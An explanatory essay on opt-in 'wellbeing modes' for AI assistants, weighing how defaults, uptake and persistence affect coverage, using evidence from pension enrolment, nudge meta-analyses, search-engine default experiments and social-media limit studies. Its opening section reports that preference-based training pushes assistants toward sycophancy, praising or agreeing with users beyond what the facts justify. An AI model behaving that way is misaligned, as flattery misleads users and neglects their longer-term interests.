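# Wellbeing modes in AI assistants: defaults, uptake and who should choose the settings

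## What a wellbeing mode is and what it means to make it the default

A wellbeing mode is a setting that makes an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, aim to serve the user's longer-term interests and not just win their approval in the moment. Depending on the product, the assistant might disagree with a bad plan, teach a method instead of giving the answer, or suggest a break after a long session. Some companies already sell assistants with such features, and some researchers want every provider to offer a wellbeing mode.

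A wellbeing mode starts either on or off, unless the provider makes people choose. This default determines whether the mode is on for people who never open the settings menu.

### The proposal

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on providers of large language models (the systems behind these assistants) to offer "at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode" optimized for long-term wellbeing. They use "wellbeing" in a broad, non-clinical sense to mean how a person's life goes in the days, weeks or months after a conversation. It includes less regret, steady progress toward goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

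They object first to how models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, raters compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer. Training then makes similar replies more likely. This works well for a summary or a piece of code, which a rater can judge on the spot, but less well for advice about a marriage, because the rater never sees what happens afterward. Raters also tend to reward agreement, so the method pushes models toward sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. Commercial incentives push models in the same direction, because a company can measure daily use and retention (the share of users who come back) far more easily than regret six months later.

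Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fair enough reply the first time. Repeated over weeks, it can put off an honest look at the situation, and no test that scores one reply at a time will ever penalize it. They would therefore train on signals that reach further ahead, and they list three, in rising order of cost:

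- Developers could score single replies for habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to take another person's perspective.
- They could train a second model to predict from half a conversation how the whole will turn out.
- They could ask consenting users, some time later, how things went, and favour the conversations that ended in less regret.

The paper also asks for constraints on harm to people outside the conversation, who have no vote when a rater picks the nicer reply.

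The wellbeing mode would be offered alongside the ordinary assistant. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding, retrieval and most office work, and they answer critics who expect an intrusive, moralizing product by pointing out that nobody has to switch the mode on. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also means the benefit depends on how many people switch the mode on, which the paper does not estimate.

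### Three roles, one request

A user of such a mode would choose a role for the assistant: concierge ("do it"), collaborator ("think with me") or coach ("challenge me"). Anderson and colleagues describe today's assistants as compliant concierges in almost all situations, except when a safety rule requires them to refuse.

Suppose a user writes that her boyfriend has cancelled dinner twice this month, and asks whether she should break up with him. A concierge answers yes or no from the facts she gave and offers to draft the breakup message. A collaborator asks what the cancellations mean to her, lays out the reasons for and against breaking up, and leaves the decision to her. A coach might remind her that in March she wanted to stop ending relationships over grievances she had never raised. It would add that nothing she has written suggests she has raised this one, and urge her to talk to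 him first. If she still wants the message, the coach writes it.

That last step is part of the design. A sterner tone alone would not turn a concierge into a coach. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to give a short reason for every challenge, based on the user's own goals or the evidence, and to let the user overrule it, change the goal or switch roles. Pushback should increase gradually, from a nudge to a challenge and, where the stakes are high, to a suggestion of outside help. The assistant should also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty on thin evidence, or lost sleep.

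In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, the same four researchers (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) place advice on two scales. One runs from challenging to soothing, and the other from advice that bypasses a person's judgment, or accepts claims without support, to advice that helps the person see the situation realistically and decide. A model that comforts is a "Healer" if it respects the person's judgment and an "Enabler" if it bypasses it. A model that challenges is a "Stoic" if it is direct but constructive and a "Doomer" if it is harsh and offers no way forward. A model that gives neutral, practical help is a "Technician". A developer who trains a model only to agree less moves it along the first scale alone, and may turn a Healer into a Doomer. If a provider released that model as a "coach" and users stopped using it, that would be poor evidence about the demand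 for coaching.

A provider can also build some of this into the ordinary assistant. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) discusses almost the same request, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", and says ChatGPT should help the person think it through with questions and pros and cons, not give them an answer. That is the collaborator's role. OpenAI announced it as upcoming behavior for ChatGPT in general and did not mention a mode that users would select.

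### Answers, limits and bundles

People use "wellbeing mode" and similar names for features that work in very different ways. The coach changes how the model answers. So do study modes, which guide a student through a problem, and so did Real Talk, a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could disagree with users and challenge their ideas. Microsoft has since withdrawn Real Talk as a separate mode, saying that it had always been an experiment and that its lessons would go into Copilot more broadly (Windows Latest, 2026).

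Limits on use concern when and how long people use an assistant, and don't change its answers. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced two such limits. With break reminders, the user chooses how much daily time with Claude should pass before a nudge appears, and can then stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. With quiet hours, the user reserves certain days and times for something else. Anyone who opens Claude in those hours sees a reminder and can press "Continue". Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* states, "Neither is a hard lock". Both are off until the user sets them up. By contrast, OpenAI's ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025 without users having to request them, with a button marked "Keep chatting".

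A provider can also apply a bundle of features to a whole group of users at once. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes one for users aged 13 to 17 that includes learning features, break reminders and parental controls.

A break reminder requires only a tap and succeeds if the user spends the evening elsewhere. A coach that tells users they are wrong causes some discomfort, and might succeed by making the conversation longer. Someone could easily want one and detest the other, so the number of people who set a break reminder can't be used to estimate how many would choose a coach.

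### One switch, four designs

A settings screen might have one switch, labelled "Coach mode". The default is the setting that applies to anyone who never touches it.

An opt-in mode is off at first, so people get the ordinary assistant until they ask for the coach, while an opt-out mode is on at first, so they get the coach until they decline it. Under active choice, there is no default setting. When people first open the app, they see two buttons, "Coach" and "Standard", with neither preselected, and they can't chat until they press one. Economists draw the same distinctions for American workplace pensions. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compares automatic enrollment, standard enrollment (employees stay out until they sign up) and "active decisions", which it defines as no default and compulsory choice.

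A locked default is one that the user cannot change alone. For example, when a fifteen-year-old tries to turn the mode off, the app sends a request to a parent. An ordinary opt-out also starts with the mode on, but the user can turn it off without anyone's approval.

A provider can keep the same default and still change how it presents the mode. It could call the mode "Honest feedback" or "Tough mode", put the switch next to the chat box or four menus down, or make it reset after every conversation. Choice architecture is the general term for decisions about how to order, word and preselect options, and how hard to make changing them. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and framing can steer people even when a mode is optional.

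A provider that makes a wellbeing mode opt-in is still choosing a default. That default is the ordinary assistant, with whatever leaning toward approval it acquired in training.

### The arithmetic of coverage

To compare these designs it helps to know how many people each one reaches. Coverage is the share of all users for whom a feature is on at a given time:

Coverage under opt-in = awareness × uptake among the aware × persistence

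Coverage under opt-out = 1 − share who leave

Total effect = coverage × effect per covered user

Awareness is the share of users who know that the feature exists. Uptake is the share of aware users who switch it on, and persistence is the share of users who switched it on and still have it on later. To "leave" means to switch the feature off; someone who stops using the product is no longer counted as a user. The total effect is an average over all users, whether or not the feature covers them.

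The share of users who have an opt-in feature turned on shrinks quickly because it is a product of three fractions. If half of users know about the feature, half of those try it and half of those keep it, one user in eight has it on.

In this invented example, an assistant has a million users, and researchers measure their wellbeing on a 100-point scale after three months. The company could offer a demanding coach as an opt-in mode or switch on a mild feature for everyone, such as one extra question before the assistant gives personal advice.

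| Invented figures | Strong coach, opt-in | Mild feature, on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of it | 40% | not needed |
| Switch it on, if aware | 10% | not needed |
| Still have it on after three months | 50% | not needed |
| Switch it off | counted above | 15% |
| Coverage | 2% | 85% |
| Gain per covered user | 10 points | 1 point |
| Average gain over all users | 0.2 points | 0.85 points |

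The coach does ten times as much for each person who has it, but the mild default does more than four times as much in total. To match that total, the coach would have to deliver 42.5 points per person. Telling every user about the coach would raise its coverage to 5% and the average gain to 0.5 points, which is still less than the default achieves. If the company instead used an active choice screen, and 30% of people picked the coach and half of them kept it, coverage would be 15% and the average gain would be 1.5 points, more than the default achieves. The ranking depends on these numbers, so it matters to find out the real ones.

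Public health researchers have used this kind of calculation for years. In *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs*, Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues (2006) multiply a program's participation rate by its effect size, to compare programs that reach many people but have small effects with intensive ones that few people join. Their hypothetical example compares telephone calls to smokers (80% take part, effect size 0.20) with group sessions plus medication (25%, effect size 0.65). The scores are nearly equal, at 0.16 for the calls and 0.1625 for the group sessions. After they subtract penalties for side effects and for reaching or helping some groups more than others, the calls score 0.03 and the group sessions 0.078. They then consider how readily clinics would adopt each program and how well staff would deliver it, and conclude that a health department would probably choose the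 calls. They acknowledge that no one can prove that multiplying reach by effect is better than adding the two or weighting them.

The last term in the formula, the gain per covered user, is unlikely to stay the same when the design changes, because a person who goes looking for a coach probably wants a challenge, while a person who finds the coach already on may ignore it or resent it. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, a study of electricity pricing, makes a similar distinction between customers who actively opt in and "complacent" ones who enroll only when the default enrolls them. The coach's 10 points in the table therefore can't simply be multiplied by 85% to get a gain of 8.5.

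An average can also hide losses. Suppose that out of every hundred users, the mild default helps eighty by one point each, harms five by ten points each, and does not affect the fifteen who switch it off. The average gain is 0.3 points, which is still higher than the opt-in coach's, but the five users who were harmed never asked for the feature.

This raises the empirical questions of whether people would switch on a wellbeing mode and keep it, and how many would turn it off if it were on by default. It also raises the question of who should set the default. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want people to be able to select a system that fosters their long-term development. In *Positive Alignment*, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines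 or enforces those goals. The distinction is clear enough when a person turns the mode on, but much less clear when a person never opens the settings screen, because a provider, a parent or a legislature will have chosen that person's setting whether the mode is on or off.

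## Experiments on default settings

Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. The share who ended up as donors was 82% in the group enrolled unless they objected, 42% in the group left out unless they signed up, and 79% in the group that had to choose with nothing preselected. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) recount this result in *The Limits of Defaults* before arguing that defaults work less reliably than policymakers tend to assume.

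Most people in the third group were willing to donate when asked, so nearly as many agreed under active choice as under the opt-out form. If users were as willing to turn on a wellbeing mode, a provider could simply ask them whether they want it.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in, on topics including insurance, flu shots, carbon offsets and end-of-life care. The comparisons covered 73,675 people, 41,952 of them from a single trial of green electricity tariffs in Germany. On average, people chose an option more often when it was preselected, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.68 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's d measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large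 one.

When there are only two options, a gap in percentage points is easier to picture. Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated d for such choices with an arcsine transformation, which also works in reverse:

d = 2 arcsin √(share under opt-out) − 2 arcsin √(share under opt-in)

With d = 0.68, an option that 50% of people choose under opt-in reaches 81% under opt-out. An option that starts at 10% reaches 38%, and one that starts at 2%, the coverage assumed earlier for an opt-in coach, reaches 21%. The gain is largest, at about 33 percentage points, when the opt-in and opt-out shares are equally far below and above 50%. In the 38 comparisons that offered two options, the average gap between opt-in and opt-out was 27 points.

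This gap could be wider in an app. People in the opt-in arm of an experiment usually see the box and leave it empty, but many users of an assistant will never see the switch, which lowers opt-in coverage further. However, the meta-analysis measures what people choose and provides little evidence on whether they keep that setting.

The results also vary widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant positive effect and ten showed no significant effect. In the other two, people chose the option less often when it was preselected. About 98% of the variation comes from real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. White and colleagues list several cases in which defaults failed. Among parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus, 75% accepted under opt-in but only 52% under opt-out. Shepherd and O'Carroll asked people about organ donation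 and found no default effect.

White and colleagues think that time pressure explains part of this. In their experiments, people decided whether to give away a small bonus, and the default mattered more when they had to decide fast, in some cases within two seconds. When they had longer, the default had little or no effect. Time pressure can't explain everything, because defaults also work for pensions, where employees have plenty of time to decide. Someone who opens an assistant to fix a spreadsheet will probably spend about two seconds on the settings, which favours whatever the provider preselected. But a coach that disagrees with them every day gives them many more chances to reconsider.

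### Advice, ownership and effort

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations from earlier work in psychology for why people keep a default. People may read the default as advice from whoever set it ("endorsement"). They may feel that the preselected option is already theirs, so giving it up feels like a loss ("endowment"). Or they may keep it because that is easiest ("ease").

Very few of the original studies had measured these channels, so two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Each point of endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an increase of 0.32 in d. Endowment, which the coders marked as absent or present, was associated with an increase of 0.31, although this result weakened under a stricter calculation. Ease made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against making much of that because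 few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments vary this a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

The three channels lead to different predictions for an AI mode. If endorsement matters most, users should keep the default if they trust the provider's motives and change it if they don't. White and colleagues cite a study in which preselecting a product option backfired when shoppers were skeptical. If an assistant starts asking questions where it used to give answers, users could easily suspect the provider of trying to save on computing costs or avoid legal trouble.

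If endowment matters most, fewer new users than existing users should leave the default. A new user who has only ever known the coach would regard it as normal. Someone who has used the ordinary assistant for two years already feels ownership of it, and would experience the new default as a loss.

If ease matters most, the default setting decides the outcome, but users of a chat product, unlike people filling in a pension form, can opt out in practice without changing the setting. Under the design that Anderson and colleagues propose, a user may overrule any challenge, so someone who types "just give me the answer" every time has effectively left the mode. The company's records would still list that person as enrolled.

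### Pension enrolment, at first and years later

In the classic field study of defaults, which looked at American workplace pensions, Madrian and Shea (2001) found that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when the employer enrolled them automatically, against 50% when they had to sign up themselves. The gap is larger than the average in the meta-analysis, even though the decision involved real money.

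However, many workers who don't join a retirement plan at first do so later. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* plots participation among workers hired before their employer introduced automatic enrolment. Participation rose from about 25% after one month to 55% after two, and peaked at about 80% by the twentieth month. So comparing workers with and without automatic enrolment in their first few months overstates the lasting difference.

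Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured the long-term effect on saving of automatic enrolment and automatic yearly increases in contributions. At nine firms that had introduced one or both, they compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, and assuming that 85% of workers would accept the yearly increases, suggests that saving rises by 2.6% of income. Accounting for what people did later reduces that estimate by 77%, to 0.6% of income.

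They give several reasons for the shrinkage:

- Workers whom nobody had enrolled automatically raised their own contributions, and closed much of the gap.
- Many workers refused the yearly increases. Across 21 plans, 43% accepted on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.
- Staff often left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and forfeited the money.
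- When people changed jobs, they withdrew much of what they had saved. Leavers cashed out 42% of balances.

Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance of the yearly increases was higher at plans run by the investment company Vanguard, at 63% after one year and 60% after three. When Choi and colleagues used Vanguard's rates, they calculated a larger effect from the increases, but it was still far below the early estimates.

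Like someone changing jobs, a user who moves to another company's assistant, or opens a work account that an employer has configured, starts again from whatever default applies there. If one provider turned a wellbeing mode on for everyone and its competitors did not, coverage would shrink as users switched assistants or accounts.

Workers who started outside the pension plan caught up by joining later, but users who start without an AI wellbeing mode may not. Many of those workers presumably wanted a pension and had put off the paperwork. Users of an ordinary assistant may never want a coach or learn that one exists. The gap between opt-in and opt-out would then last longer for an AI mode than it did for pensions, as long as users given the mode by default kept it.

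### The dispute over publication bias

If small experiments get published mainly when they find striking results, a meta-analysis will overestimate the effect. Researchers have argued about this problem mostly for nudges in general. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. Defaults and reminders are both nudges.

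Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.45, which a later correction lowered to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques compared, at 0.62. But smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of selective publication. Mertens and colleagues calculated that moderate publication bias would reduce the average to 0.31, and severe bias to 0.03.

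Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several statistical models of publication bias and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. Their corrected average effect for all nudges was 0.04. The effects of nudges that supply information or help people act on their intentions fell to about zero. The average for the group that contains defaults fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. The uncertainty ranges reach from zero to above 0.4, and they call the evidence for this group undecided. The group also includes other nudges, such as changing the range of options, and they give no separate figure for defaults.

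Several critics think this correction goes too far. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object that the average mixes unrelated things. The largest effect on food choices in the dataset, d = 3.08, comes from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and people ate more of it. They also point out that Maier and colleagues estimate an effect of zero for financial nudges, with no variation between studies. Taken literally, this would mean that neither preselecting a type of car insurance nor reminding borrowers of an honour code has any effect. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the effect of automatic enrolment on pension participation.

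Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the near-zero average comes from models that assume the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero contains about as many nudges that backfire as nudges that work, yet 91% of the reported effects are positive. The models can reconcile the two only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. But the reported effects would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most did very little and some did a lot, and the data alone cannot show which explanation is right. Even in the model that Maier and colleagues used, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

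Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, that again found an average effect of nudges close to zero after correction. The researchers found no circumstances in which nudges reliably do better, but they also rated most of the meta-analyses as poor, so this is weak evidence that no such circumstances exist.

Some government agencies keep a record of every trial they run, which lets researchers avoid the problem of selective publication. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) compared 126 trials by two American "nudge units", covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the government trials. The typical treatment group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government ones, so a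 journal trial needed a much larger effect to reach statistical significance. In the version later published in *Econometrica*, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge.

The fall from 8.7 to 1.4 points cannot be assumed to apply to defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos removed default changes from both samples to keep the nudges comparable. The agencies had tested hardly any defaults anyway, because institutional constraints largely ruled them out. DellaVigna and Linos cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues as a reason to think that defaults have larger effects than the letters and emails in their sample.

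Correcting for missing studies probably reduces the estimated effect of defaults less than that of other nudges, although none of these papers proves it. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own collection, studies with large effects seemed to be missing, and filling those gaps raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. That check is unreliable when results vary so much, but Simmons and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the gaps, which is that researchers may not bother to test a default when everyone already knows it will work. The pension research is more persuasive. Many studies have found that automatic enrolment sharply raises participation, and Choi and colleagues, the most skeptical about its long-run value, don't dispute that. This evidence still doesn't make 0.68 a good forecast for a new default in a new product.

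### Changing the default search engine

The experiment that comes closest to a setting in an AI assistant concerns web search, which people also use many times a day. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. About 96% searched mainly with Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups and followed them for two months. The final analysis covers 1,461 people.

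One group had to choose a default search engine and then received instructions for setting it. A second group could earn $10 by making Microsoft's Bing their default for two days, and received no further instructions after that. A third group could earn money, usually $10, by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose whether to keep using it.

| Google users | Bing's share of searches while payments ran | Bing's share by the end |
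|---|---|---|
| Control group | no payment | 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% |
| Paid to change the default for two days, then left alone | 73% | 40% |
| Paid to use Bing for two weeks, then active choice | 60% | 22% |

Active choice changed very little for Google users, only 1.2% of whom picked Bing, whereas 79% of people given the neutral organ-donor form agreed to donate. Among the few participants who had started with Bing, 14% picked Google, so the default had kept some people on Bing who preferred Google.

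The changed default had a much larger effect. Of the people offered $10 to have Bing as their default for two days, 81% accepted. They were then free to switch back, and many did, but Bing's share levelled off at 40% after about four weeks. In a survey at the end, 42% of those still on Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and another 38% said they wanted to keep it.

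The paid trial separates these two reasons because everyone in it had to make a fresh decision after two weeks, so forgetfulness can't explain why people stayed with Bing. Of the people who had switched to Bing for $10, 33% chose to stay, though almost none of those who stayed would have picked it beforehand. When Allcott and colleagues asked them why they stayed, 66% said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said that they had got used to it.

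Allcott and colleagues also fitted an economic model to the results. They estimated that the cost of switching is close to zero but that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, meaning that they never reconsider their search engine. Making a setting easy to change therefore doesn't help users who never think about changing it.

They then used the model to simulate several policies. If Bing became the default in every browser, its market share would rise by 39 percentage points, but the average user would lose the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing. A more promising policy would make Bing the default at first and show users a choice screen later. Google's share would then fall by 15 points, and users would be about as well off as before.

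A provider could copy this design by turning a wellbeing mode on for new users and asking them after two weeks whether to keep it. Few people have used an assistant that challenges them, so most would be guessing if they had to make an active choice on the first day, before trying the mode.

The comparison has limits. The participants agreed to the change and took money for it, so they had no reason to resent it, as they might if a company changed a setting without warning. They came from a panel of paid survey takers and used desktop computers. Bing and Google also do much the same job, so a person who forgets to switch back loses little.

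Active choice sometimes has a larger effect on software too. Takshashila's *Browser Choice vs Defaults* (2026) describes research on the screens for choosing a web browser that European law requires phones to show. Many users chose a browser other than the preinstalled one, perhaps because more people already had a rival in mind.

### Where defaults lose their hold

People with strong preferences tend to override a default. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the researchers behind the 2019 meta-analysis, suggests that this is why defaults have less effect on environmental choices, on which people have firm and divided views, than on choices of consumer products. The article gives the search engine as an example of a choice that people care little about. In the later experiment, this was true of some users, but others cared a lot. An offer of $1 was enough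 to bring Bing's share to 31%, but $25 brought it only to 74%. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, likewise reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option.

Users have strong preferences about how an AI assistant handles some requests but not others. A programmer who wants a bug fixed would switch off a mode that asked what she had learned from the bug. The same programmer may have no settled view about how an assistant should discuss her marriage. A default limited to personal advice would therefore meet less resistance than one that covered everything.

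A default also fails when people are regularly reminded of its cost. Beshears, Guo and colleagues, in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied a pension plan that took 12% of pay unless the employee changed the rate. Employees could see the cost in every pay cheque, and after a year only 25% were still at that rate. In Britain, by contrast, opt-outs did not rise significantly when the minimum contribution went from 2% to 8% of income, but the employer's share also grew, so opting out meant giving up more money.

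A demanding coach fully meets this condition, because it causes its user effort or discomfort whenever it pushes back. One extra question before personal advice is much less of a burden, and a break reminder is no burden until it appears. How long users keep the default will therefore depend heavily on which feature the provider turns on.

Most versions of a wellbeing mode would let users leave with one click. An easy exit doesn't necessarily make people abandon a default, as the people who stayed on Bing show. It matters more when something keeps reminding people that they can leave. Choi and colleagues suspect that workers in their sample refused so many contribution increases because each one was more noticeable than in Vanguard's plans. People can use a search engine without paying much attention to it, but a user whose coach has just told her she is wrong is paying full attention, and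 the switch may be right next to the chat box. A company that would rather she used the ordinary assistant can make the switch even more prominent.

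## Experiments with self-imposed screen-time limits

A user who wants a coach but expects to lose patience with it could ask for an off switch that takes effect only the next morning. Economists call such self-imposed limits on future behaviour commitment devices. If enough people want them, providers could leave a wellbeing mode opt-in and still expect many users to choose it. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies in which researchers let people restrict their own social media use on their phones.

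### Why people put off a setting they want

Present bias is the tendency to give immediate drawbacks and pleasures more weight than later ones. It can stop people from switching on a feature even when they know about it and expect to benefit.

Suppose that setting up a wellbeing mode costs a user effort k today and brings her a benefit b every day from tomorrow. She counts today's effort in full but multiplies everything later by β, a number between 0 and 1. If she acts today and not tomorrow, the effort weighs k instead of βk, so it feels heavier by k(1 − β). In return she gets one extra day of benefit, which she values at βb. She therefore waits whenever

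b < k(1 − β)/β

With k = 10 and β = 0.7, the threshold is about 4.3, so a user who would gain 3 a day waits, even if the gains would last for months. Over 100 days, the mode would give her 300 for an effort of 10. Setting it up today is worth −10 + 0.7 × 300 = 200 to her. Setting it up tomorrow loses one day's benefit but is worth 0.7 × (297 − 10) = 200.9. She values both plans highly but slightly prefers to set it up tomorrow.

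She keeps delaying because each day she expects to act tomorrow. Today, she gives tomorrow's effort and all the later benefits the same weight of 0.7, so she sees no reason to wait longer than that. When tomorrow comes, the effort is immediate again, and she puts it off for the same reason. After a month she has lost about 90 to avoid an effort of 10, without ever deciding against the mode.

A user who understood this about herself would know that if she doesn't act today, she may not act for weeks. Even a two-day wait would mean a loss of 2 × 0.7 × 3 = 4.2, which is more than the 3 she gains by postponing the effort, so she would delay by one day at most. She might also want a commitment device, which someone who trusts her future self completely has no reason to accept, however weak her self-control is.

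The threshold is proportional to the setup effort k, so a provider can get more users to turn the mode on by making setup easier. If a one-button prompt cuts the effort from 10 to 1, the threshold falls to 0.43 and the user who would gain 3 a day acts at once. But present bias also keeps people in defaults that are bad for them. If the mode is on from the start, makes a user worse off by 3 a day and takes an effort of 10 to switch off, she will keep delaying that too.

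A coach's challenges are also unpleasant at the time and may only help later, if at all, so a user who turned the coach on in a reflective moment may want to turn it off in the middle of an argument. An off switch that takes effect the next day would prevent that, if she were willing to accept the delay.

### Paying people to cut down and letting them set limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) describe a spring 2020 experiment that tested whether people want screen-time limits on their phones. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram and had them install Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded how long they used each of their other apps. The 1,933 people covered by the results initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the researchers group together as social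 media.

The experiment ran in three-week periods and had two treatments, which the researchers assigned independently and at random. They offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one period, up to $150. They gave 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily limit on any app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Depending on the version of the tool, the person could then get more time immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all that day. Participants earned nothing for setting limits.

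The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received the offer still used social media 19 minutes a day less than those who hadn't, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes a day less. Using social media less had evidently weakened the habit.

The limit tool cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The reduction was still 19 minutes in the last week, so novelty can't explain much of it. About 89% of people with the tool set a binding limit at some point, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks.

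A limit counts as "binding" if the person had exceeded it on even one day before the experiment, which is a lenient standard. The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if people had kept to them, but many gave themselves extra time. About half the time they saved on social media went to other apps on the same phone.

Allcott and colleagues also measured how much people valued the tool by asking them to choose between keeping it for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money. The average participant would give up $4.20 to keep it, and 58% would give up some money. This is hard to explain unless people expect to have trouble controlling themselves, but they underestimated how much. People with neither treatment used social media about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average.

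The effects on wellbeing were small. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones longer than intended. The payments raised a broader index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, but the evidence for this gain weakened after correcting for testing several outcomes. The limit tool raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Concentration improved, but happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

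The 0.04 corresponds to the total effect in the coverage formula, and it was small even though coverage was very high. High uptake alone would therefore not make a wellbeing mode worthwhile. Larger benefits may take longer than three to six weeks to appear, and a feature that improved an assistant's advice might do more good than one that saves 22 minutes.

### How the model gets to 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, about twice the reduction that the limit tool produced. The estimate is higher because it comes from an economic model that includes both temptation, which makes people use social media more than they would have chosen in advance, and habit, which makes today's use increase later demand.

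The researchers first estimated the effect of temptation in dollars. Paying participants $2.50 an hour to reduce their use cut it by 56 minutes a day, which implies that a cut of a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour. The limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks, the same reduction that a charge of $1.09 an hour (2.68 × 24.3/60) would have produced. If the tool removes all temptation, then temptation increases use as much as a subsidy of $1.09 for every hour on social media.

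The second step adds habit, which they measured from the way the payments' effect faded, from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12. The model keeps a running stock of past use. A fraction ρ of the stock and of current use carries over into the next three weeks, and each unit of stock raises use by λ. In the long run,

lasting effect = immediate effect ÷ (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ))

The fading pattern gives ρ = 0.299 and λ = 1.15, so the term subtracted from 1 is about 0.49. A lasting cut of one minute a day therefore weakens the habit enough to remove another 0.49 minutes, which weakens it further, and so on until the total cut reaches about 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 minutes by 1.96 gives 48 minutes, or 31% of the original 153.

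According to the model, the limit tool's effect should have grown over the twelve weeks as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, or that people's motivation to use the limits faded. Other assumptions probably make the 31% estimate too low. The tool can't have removed all temptation, since people kept giving themselves more time, and most alternative versions of the model produce larger figures. The experiment measured a 16% reduction, while the 31% is a reasonable but uncertain projection of what would happen if self-control problems disappeared for good.

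Averages also hide large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 60 minutes for 32%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. The brief concludes that tools people choose themselves may suit this problem better than uniform rules.

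It also suggests that governments could require companies to prompt users regularly to consider limits, or even to set default limits that users can adjust or turn off. A default limit would reach the heaviest users without waiting for them to act, but it would also reach the 42%. How much the limit bothered them would depend on how easily they could remove it.

### Pauses, reminders and hard blocks

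The limits in Phone Dashboard were stricter than most. The app one sec is gentler. When someone tries to open an app such as Instagram, it shows a short breathing exercise and then lets them choose not to continue. Psychologists at the Max Planck Institute and Heidelberg University followed 280 users for six weeks, as TIME reported. Users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app, and they made fewer attempts over time. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, reports that these two effects together reduced actual openings by 57%. These users had chosen the apps they wanted to open less often, so the figure doesn't show how the pause would affect someone who hadn't asked for it.

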